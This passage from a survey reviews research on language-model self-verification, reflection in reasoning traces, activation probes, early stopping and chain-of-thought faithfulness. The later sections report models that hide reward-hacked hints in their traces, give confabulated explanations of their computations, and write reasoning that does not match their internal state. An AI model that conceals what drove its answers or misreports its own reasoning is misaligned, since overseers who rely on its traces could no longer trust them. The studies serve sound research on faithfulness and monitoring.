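Shao and colleagues don't say how often their generator wrongly approved its own proofs. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for much smaller models on problems with known answers. In earlier results that it uses for comparison, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. The model solved an average of 41.7% of problems across five benchmarks, and its verdicts on its own answers were right 46.6% of the time. If it had called every answer correct, it would have been right 41.7% of the time, so its verdicts added very little.

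FABSVer trains the model to give its reasoning, an answer and a verdict on that answer in one response. Ordinary software can compute the reward, because it only has to compare the answer with the known one:

- A correct answer that the model judges correct earns 1.
- A correct answer that the model judges incorrect earns 0.5.
- An incorrect answer that the model judges incorrect earns 0.25.
- An incorrect answer that the model judges correct earns nothing, and neither does a badly formatted response.

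With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were correct 73.7% of the time, and it solved slightly more problems, 44.1%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave correct verdicts 79.8% of the time, up from 26.8% under ordinary training.

The averages make the improvement look larger than it was. The smallest model solved 26.6% of the problems, so calling every answer incorrect would have made 73.4% of its verdicts right. On AIME, a difficult American contest, the larger model solved 13.8% of problems and 85.8% of its verdicts were right, slightly below the 86.2% it would have reached by always saying "incorrect". The clearest evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones comes from benchmarks where it solved more problems. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, 88.3% of its verdicts were right, compared with the 77.4% it would have reached by calling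 every answer correct.

Early in training, the models learned the opposite shortcut of calling nearly all their answers correct. The reward for verdicts rose only because the answers were improving. The models didn't begin to identify their errors until that improvement slowed.

### Training on verification alone

FABSVer rewards answers and verdicts together, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve math problems. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, with no reward for solving the problems. Software labelled the solutions by comparing them with known answers. Each training batch for the second copy contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would be correct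 only half the time.

Even so, it solved about as many problems as the copy trained to solve them, and its responses were shorter. The table gives averages over six math benchmarks.

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
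| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The gains over the original models were sometimes modest. With majority voting, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to verify. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training only to solve, raising the average for the largest model from 38.9% to 40.3%.

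Chen, Wang and colleagues think that verification training helps a model notice when its reasoning is going wrong. They planted mistakes in partly finished solutions and found that the verification-trained model recovered more often than the other models. Part of this effect may simply come from better problem solving. A model can judge a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the results, so rewarding good verdicts indirectly rewards good solving. The experiments used only small models and mathematics, and it isn't clear whether the result holds for larger models.

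### What the grader can see

DeepSeek's verifier receives only the problem and the written proof, not the generator's activations, so it would evaluate a proof by a student or another model in the same way. The generator could also draw on its own activations when it evaluates a proof it has just written. But its reward depends on agreeing with the verifier, so nothing in the training encourages it to use information that an outside reader would lack.

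The skill also transfers to other models' work. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked their models to judge solutions by a DeepSeek model, and verification training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%. The two larger models gained 5 to 6 points. We would expect this if training had taught the models to find errors in mathematical text. Their self-evaluations can be accurate, but they don't meet the internality and privileged-access requirements because they are based on the written proof.

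A model may even be a worse judge of its own solutions than of other models'. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested this with 37 models. It defined the gain from a verifier as the share of correct solutions among those the verifier accepts, minus the share among all solutions. If 60% of all solutions are correct and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from a different model family. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own work. Reasoning training also made models more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. This may be partly because these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. In one family, 96% of solutions contained phrases such as "let me check".

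*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, suggests that this is not favouritism. It found that judges gave almost no extra credit to models from their own family once the analysis accounted for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge. The two findings are compatible if related models tend to miss the same errors without preferring each other's style.

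Shared errors limit what repeated grading can achieve. If each evaluation had an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 evaluations would all miss it would be less than one in a million. In practice, the evaluations are not independent. Moshkov and colleagues accepted a proof only if 16 evaluations by two versions of Nemotron all gave it full marks. On a test set of 300 proofs, this rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones but also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. One accepted proof passed eight more evaluations by a third version of the model, even though a counterexample refuted its main claim. At the IMO itself, the system's own graders and a jury of three models from other companies both gave it about 32 points, two more than the official score, with all of the excess on the two problems it had failed to solve.

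Model graders also still agree with human experts less than the experts agree with each other. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts were within one point of each other on 85% of them. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts' overall level of agreement. Better training may narrow the gap. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier, trained with a meta-verification reward, that outperformed GPT-5.5 when it accepted a proof only if all eight of its evaluations were favourable.

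### A check that does not depend on the model

To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or a language model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in the tools that help write a proof can't make the result unsound. In the earlier example, the rule for cancelling x − y would require a proof that x − y is not zero. Without one, the kernel would reject the argument, no matter how confident the model was or how often it had approved its own work.

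According to Lean's manual, users must still trust that its logic is sound, that the kernel's code is correct and that the formal statement of the theorem contains no human error. The kernel has had faults. Release notes from July 2026 (Lean, 2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, including a false one. Even so, programmers can find and repair such a bug in a fixed piece of software, whereas a model's blind spots may change with every round of training.

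Formal proof also takes extra work because most mathematics is written in ordinary prose, which someone has to translate before Lean can check it. When Lean rejects a translated proof, the error may be in the translation rather than the original argument. DeepSeek's approach avoids translation, which is its main attraction for problems that are hard to state formally.

A successful check can mislead in a similar way, because a correct formal proof may establish something other than the original claim. For example, the formal version might require a number to be positive when the problem allows it to be zero. The kernel would still accept the proof, since it checks only the formal version. For the 2026 IMO, *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines informal reasoning with Lean, added an automated judge to compare the formal proof with the original problem and the informal solution. A solution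 counted as complete only if it passed both Lean and this judge.

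## What re-checking changes in a reasoning trace

Most reasoning is not verified by a proof checker, so a model working through a contest problem or a chemistry question has to rely on its own checks. Reasoning models check their work often, and their traces are full of remarks such as "wait" and "let me check that again".

### Where "wait" comes from

Language models occasionally write remarks such as "wait" even without special training. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as scaling up this habit rather than creating it. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so if traces that contain "wait" reach the right answer more often, training makes the word more likely. Many smaller reasoning models learn the habit by training on traces that a larger model wrote.

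A model may write "wait" in its reasoning without having noticed a problem, although a person who says it has usually noticed something. A reward for the final answer doesn't require the model to have any doubt when it writes the word. A model could earn the same reward by checking at random, as long as the checks did no harm, and such a reward doesn't penalize the extra length. The word itself can also prompt a correction, since adding it after an error is often enough to start one.

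Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label the steps in math traces from four reasoning models. Steps in which the model checked, criticized or revised its own reasoning often made up about a third or more of the trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, while others switched to a new approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

### Counting changes of answer

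These counts depend on GPT-5's judgment of what each step was for. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test based on whether the model's answer changed. A long trace often reaches an answer, continues, and states an answer several more times before it ends. Kang and colleagues had a language model read each trace line by line and record every line that gave a candidate answer. The language model also completed trivial last steps, so if a problem asked for m + n and a line gave the fraction m/n, it recorded the sum. Separate software then checked whether each candidate was right by comparing it with the known answer.

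Everything after the first candidate counts as reflection. Each stretch between one candidate and the next belongs to one of five types:

- A right answer stays right.
- A wrong answer stays the same.
- A wrong answer becomes right.
- A wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer.
- A right answer becomes wrong.

Suppose the correct answer is 15 and a reasoning trace gives 12, 12, 15 and 15 in turn. The model first repeats a wrong answer, then corrects it, then repeats the right one. Kang and colleagues call both repetitions confirmatory and the change from 12 to 15 corrective.

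They applied this method to eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion weights. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of math problems, more than half of them on the difficult AIME contests. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%.

The effect on accuracy was correspondingly small. Final answers were right 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than first answers, depending on the model. Kang and colleagues report that reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, although the average token counts they list give about 15% to 41%. Models also tended to reflect more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 but 3.7 on the harder 2025 AIME.

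These figures make reflection look more wasteful than it is. Most first answers were right, and the best a check can do with a right answer is confirm it. Also, a single correction followed by five confirmations counts as one corrective reflection and five confirmatory ones. The number of wrong first answers the model repaired is more informative. Averaged over the five problem sets, Qwen3-8B's first answers were wrong 18.8% of the time and its final answers 15.3% of the time, so reflection removed almost a fifth of the errors. The error rate fell by two-thirds on MATH500, from 7.8% to 2.6%, but only from 18.3% to 17.9% on the 2024 AIME.

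Some of the gain on easy problems may not be real. Human annotators rejected about 6% of a sample of extracted answers, and a mistake in extracting the first candidate would look like an error the model later fixed. Even so, the contrast fits the experiments on planted and natural errors. Checking helps most with slips on problems the model can solve, and does little when the model has taken a wrong approach to a hard one.

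### What training on reflection teaches

Reflection changes few answers, yet models trained on long, reflective traces do much better. To investigate why, Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection in the training traces. They selected traces that stated the correct answer more than six times, then cut copies of them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then finished it from the cut so that it didn't end abruptly. Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection, which had longer traces, covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set with the least.

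Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on these sets. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the most reflective set gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference and reflection for only 0.3, even though the models wrote over 5,000 more tokens of reflection per problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, reflection accounted for a larger share of the difference, 1.15 of 3.8 points, and first answers accounted for the other 2.65.

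Reinforcement learning also improved models mostly through better first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. The smaller one gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, while the larger one gained 4.6 and 0.3.

Their explanation is that a trace with many rechecks shows several ways to solve the same problem, so a model that learns from it gets better at solving problems in general. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The cut traces also contained mostly confirmations, so perhaps a model could learn little about correction from them.

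To address that second point, Kang and colleagues used about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a successful correction and a trace with only confirmations. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the best and worst mixtures, with no consistent trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between about 4% and 6%.

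This is consistent with Tsui's success with training on corrections, because his model rarely checked its work before that training, and he tested it on planted errors. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the model learned to check from every mixture, and the errors were its own. Examples of corrections can apparently teach a model to check, but in their experiment they did not make the model better at repairing its own errors.

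### Reading the answer before the trace gives it

A model may favour an answer internally long before it writes that answer as a candidate, and in that case even the reasoning before the first written answer may change little. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such early commitment in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux covers general and academic knowledge, and many of its questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

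They compared three ways to predict the model's final choice from an unfinished trace:

- A probe reads the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning there and makes the model choose A, B, C or D at once.
- A trace reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text so far. Its instructions are to infer which choice the model is heading for, without solving the question, and to give no prediction if the text is not clear.

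An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activations at a single token, predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, hardly better than chance. A probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, with learned weights, was right 88% of the time. Evidently, the model does not represent its current answer in a readable form at every token. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the successful probe was not computing the answers itself.

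On MMLU-Redux, both the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the trace reader became as accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the eventual choice was over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

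On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the trace reader's accuracy rose over a trace. A gap near 0 between the two rates means the written reasoning keeps pace with the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Smaller models also showed less early commitment on MMLU-Redux, presumably because the same questions were harder for them.

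"Performative" is a strong word for some of this reasoning. At the start of a trace there is almost no text to read, so a gap between the text and the activations at that point shows only that the model can guess its eventual answer without reasoning. A student who is 90% sure of an answer can still have good reason to check it. The evidence counts more strongly against treating the trace as a record of the model's doubts, because the text can sound undecided when the activations already indicate a firm choice.

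### Doubt in the text and doubt in the activations

Boppana and colleagues then asked whether "wait" and similar remarks accompany real uncertainty. They used Gemini to mark the steps at which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained 20 such remarks per thousand steps, compared with 45 in the other traces. GPT-OSS made more of these remarks overall but showed a similar contrast, with 53 per thousand steps in the consistently high-confidence traces and 96 in the others.

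The remarks are therefore about twice as common when the model is less certain. This is a weaker relationship than the abstract's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. The comparison is also between whole traces, so hard questions could produce both more uncertainty in the activations and more "wait" in the text without one causing the other.

A closer link between the text and the probe would show up in the timing of their changes. This was clear in one case, where DeepSeek-R1 was asked about the output of a line of Python 3 and first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. When the trace reached the difference between the versions, the answers from the text and the probe changed at about the same point. Results across many traces were mixed. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of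 a large change in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the window length and the threshold for a large change.

This is compatible with the finding that over 90% of reflections confirm the previous answer. Kang and colleagues measured whether the answer changed, while Boppana and colleagues measured whether the model was uncertain, and a model can be uncertain about an answer that it then confirms. For example, a recheck might raise a model's confidence from 60% to 95% without changing its answer. Kang and colleagues would count that as a confirmation, while a probe would detect a large change in confidence.

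The two studies also cover different parts of the trace. Kang and colleagues start counting at the first written answer, so they leave out any doubts the model resolved earlier. That omission can't be the main reason most checks confirm the earlier result, because Long and colleagues included those earlier checks and found nearly as many confirmations. A model can check more often when it is unsure and still confirm its earlier result nearly every time.

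### Steps selected because nothing changed

In a third study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that most of the mismatch between trace and activations is empty continuation. They examined nine open models on seven benchmarks, one reasoning step at a time, using the logit lens, which applies the network's final output stage to activations from its inner layers to show which token those activations favour. At each step they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 inside the model and whether it had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps.

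The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, 58% of the total, was what they call confabulated steps, in which the trace continues but the internal answer does not change. To see whether such steps might be useful verification, they searched 314 traces containing 1,704 confabulated steps for changes of answer and found none. They argue that if the steps were real checks, at least a few should have led to a revision.

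But the selection rule nearly guarantees that no answer will change. A step counts as confabulated only if it changes the probability of the answer by less than 0.02. In the 314 traces, that probability averaged 0.85 during the selected steps. A step that took it from 0.85 to 0.40, as a successful check of a mistaken answer might, could not have entered the sample. Each trace had five or six selected steps, so even if their changes all went the same way, they would add up to only about 0.1. The lack of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was checking. The fact that 90% of the steps changed the probability by less than 0.001 is somewhat better evidence, since the rule would have allowed changes twenty times as large.

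The 58% figure has a related weakness. Li and colleagues define a confabulated step as one with a mismatch and a flat probability, but the probability does not have to be high. A step could qualify because the answer had appeared in the text while the internal estimate stayed low, which is nearly the opposite of early commitment.

Their interventions are better evidence, because the result could have gone either way. In 1,733 traces, they replaced the words of a confabulated step with words from another trace and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Replacing a neighbouring or random step in the same way lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Most confabulated steps seem dispensable, although replacing them lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on one logic benchmark.

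Li and colleagues also cut traces short at a confabulated step. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. This comparison favors the confabulated step, because they chose the one with the highest answer probability, while a random cut may fall before the model has found the answer. The advantage was 2.8 points over a cut one or two steps away, and it disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, the benchmarks that require the most computation.

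### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. If confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.25, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 after sentences one to four, the boundary is the second sentence, where confidence rises by 0.65.

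Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning was necessary, dropping those where the model could answer correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5. This filter removes the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

Even in the remaining traces, commitment tended to be sudden and early. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The model reached its boundary between 43% and 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the benchmark, while Google's Gemma 4 reached it between 13% and 23% of the way through. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found that difficulty mattered most.

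Before the boundary, models sometimes settled temporarily on a different answer. Traces where this happened were more than twice as long as those where it didn't. After the boundary, forced answers almost always matched the final one, though the text still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues call this later part epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the decision without affecting it.

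Some of this pattern also arises because the boundary is identified in hindsight. If a late check overturned an earlier answer and sharply raised the model's confidence, that check would become the boundary, so the method tends to place successful corrections at or before the boundary. The more important result is how early the boundary falls, which the definition doesn't determine.

In a separate test on AIME problems, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in only 61%. The later text still affected the answer in some runs. Changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of them, perhaps because a trace often restates its answer near the end. Scalena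 and colleagues also note that rechecking could have benefits that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as preparing the model for follow-up questions.

### Probes for whether an answer is right

A model can commit early to a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the activations also indicate if an intermediate answer is correct.

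The researchers divided traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", merging neighbouring chunks so that each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answers and checked them against the known solution. The researchers then trained a probe to predict whether each chunk's answer was right from the model's last-layer activations at the end of the chunk. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

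Since most intermediate answers on the easier problems were right, the researchers used AUROC as their main measure, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the MATH problems and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was above 0.9 on AIME. The probes were also well calibrated on most of the datasets, so answers scored near 80% were right about 80% of the time.

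The signal transferred better to some kinds of problems than to others. A probe trained on MATH worked on GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Probes trained on the other datasets often ranked AIME answers fairly well, but their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 25 to 31 percentage points. The signal looks more like a set of cues that vary with the subject than a general sense of being right.

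Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are correct but fail to use this information. A classifier can indeed predict correctness from the model's activations, and the model often keeps checking after the classifier would have been confident enough to stop. But this doesn't show that the model knows it is right in a sense it could report. The classifier learned from thousands of answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and the model may have no mechanism for extracting the same information and using it to end the trace.

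Part of the signal might also reflect how hard the problem is, which an outside reader could judge too. The main experiments don't test this by training a classifier in the same way on the text alone, and they don't change the signal to see whether the model then checks more or less.

None of these experiments shows introspection. A written "wait" is a loosely accurate sign of uncertainty, but no one has shown that it meets the grounding, internality or metacognitive-representation criteria. A probe's reading of the activations does not qualify either, because it is not a report by the model.

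### What early stopping saves

Probes can still be useful without introspection, because outside software can act on their output. In early stopping, the software ends the model's reasoning once a signal passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues stopped their Llama 8B model at the first intermediate answer to which the probe assigned at least an 85% chance of being correct. On MATH, this saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% without lowering accuracy. At a similar trace length, stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% using the probe.

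Kang and colleagues used two small models instead of activations. One detected candidate answers in Qwen3-8B's text, and the other took only the question as input and determined whether to stop at the first candidate or the third. The table compares the methods and gives accuracy as a share of the model's full-trace accuracy.

| Study | Signal for stopping | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
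| Zhang and colleagues | Probe for a right answer | MATH | 24% | Over 99% |
| Boppana and colleagues | Probe for the final choice | MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% |
| Boppana and colleagues | Probe for the final choice | GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% |
| Scalena and colleagues | Probe for commitment | MATH-500 | 26% | 98% |
| Kang and colleagues | Candidate answers in the text | Five math sets | 24.5% | 97% |

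The models and tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The largest saving came on MMLU-Redux, where the model often had its answer before it began to reason. On mathematics, all three methods saved about a quarter of the tokens, including the one that read only text. Long and colleagues instead let the reasoning continue but interrupted individual rechecks. Their system compared each new recheck with a store of past ones and told the model to move on if similar checks had rarely found an error. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens with about the same accuracy.

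All of these methods reduce the compute that reasoning takes but do little to make it more accurate. A probe that gives an answer a low score can keep the model working, but it doesn't identify the faulty step. Stopping early also removes the occasional check that would have caught a mistake. On benchmarks they had not trained on, the probes of Scalena and colleagues fired before the commitment boundary, the point where the model settles on its answer, in up to 21% of Qwen3-14B's traces.

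## Causes of an answer that the reasoning trace leaves out

People often read a reasoning trace as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. If a trace argues from a patient's blood tests to a diagnosis, the reader assumes that the blood tests led the model to that diagnosis. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reports the factors that produced the answer. To test this, they need to know at least one of those factors without relying on the trace, and the easiest way is to plant one themselves.

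### The hint experiment

Miles Turpin and three colleagues made this approach well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing one of the answers to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

Most later studies follow the same basic procedure. The researchers ask a question and record the model's answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, and count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint:

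faithfulness rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced cases

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to each of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, for a total of 5,976 runs with the professor hint. In 2,034 of these runs, the model changed its earlier answer to the professor's. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace relied on the hint in 1,097 of those 2,034 runs, a faithfulness rate of 53.9%. The rate excludes the other 3,942 runs because the hint did not visibly change the answer.

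Young's design copies the first major test of reasoning models, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. According to Young's summary, when a hint had changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model trained through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

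Even so, reasoning models seem to disclose such causes more often than ordinary models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of cue. Depending on the kind, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue in 0% to 59% of the cases where the model had switched its answer, compared with 0% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### One set of traces, two faithfulness rates

The 12 models Young tested acknowledged hints more often than those in the Anthropic study. With Sonnet as the judge, their rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had been updated or the judge applied a looser standard.

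The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran other classifiers on the same 10,276 influenced traces. One first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If it found none, a panel of three language models decided. The table compares its results with Sonnet's.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Sonnet as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
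|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
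| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two classifiers disagree mainly about what counts as an acknowledgment. Suppose a trace notes that a professor favours C, works through the problem and settles on C. The phrase search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet had to judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer, so it might count the same trace as unfaithful. For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that they rejected. This hint therefore has the highest acknowledgment rate under the phrase search and panel, but the second lowest under Sonnet.

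The models' rankings also change with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Sonnet. Young doesn't claim that either classifier is right, and had no human labels to check them against. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined an acknowledgment, and small differences between studies mean little.

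Readers who see only the final answer learn even less about hints. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning trace and the final answer separately for hint-related words. Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer, 55.4% had such words only in the trace, 32.4% in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

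This is weaker evidence of concealment than the paper's title implies. The models were prompted to select exactly one answer, so a short reply with no reasons would count as an omission. Some of the keywords, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", are also common in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand tokens is much more likely to contain them by chance than a brief answer is. Even so, anyone monitoring only the answers would miss most of the influence.

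### How much a hint has to matter

A model that wavers between options may switch to the hinted answer by chance, so the switch alone doesn't prove that the hint caused it. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. It also makes the questions open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

Even a hint with a real effect may only make an answer more likely. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this by running three small models hundreds of times on each prompt. The prompts said that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. If p is the probability of that answer without the hint, its log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the hint added a roughly constant amount on average:

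log-odds with hint = log-odds without hint + Δ

If Δ were 1, an answer the model gave 10% of the time would rise to about 23%, and one it gave half the time would rise to 73%. Hints from the dog had almost the same effect as hints from the friend, and hints from the professor had a larger one. This influence was explicit in some traces. One Qwen model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." In further tests with two of the models, a hint still raised the odds of the answer when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero.

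When a hint raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 73%, many of the traces that reach that answer would have reached it anyway. In those cases, a trace might be faithful without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue more broadly, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful, since a trace has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into a short text. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test counted as faithful on other measures. This argument is a fair defence of traces that leave out minor influences, but it is less convincing when the omitted hint reversed the answer, because a reader would most want to know about that influence.

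Traces can also mislead without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes models that were asked, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers attribute these contradictory answers to a bias that the models then justified.

### Carrying the one

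An explanation can be false as well as incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found that Claude had used a different method.

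The researchers first built a replacement model that approximates Claude's activations with features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then graphed how the features active on this problem influenced one another and the answer. To check such graphs, they suppress some of the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as predicted.

The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "near 92". The other found the exact last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Neither path added the columns in turn and carried a 1.

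Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training shaped the circuits that produce correct sums, while the explanation imitates human explanations, which describe the method taught in school. Claude's explanation resembles human confabulation and fails the first criterion for introspective awareness, which is accuracy. A trace that correctly names a planted hint can meet that criterion, but it doesn't show privileged access, because anyone can read the hint in the prompt.

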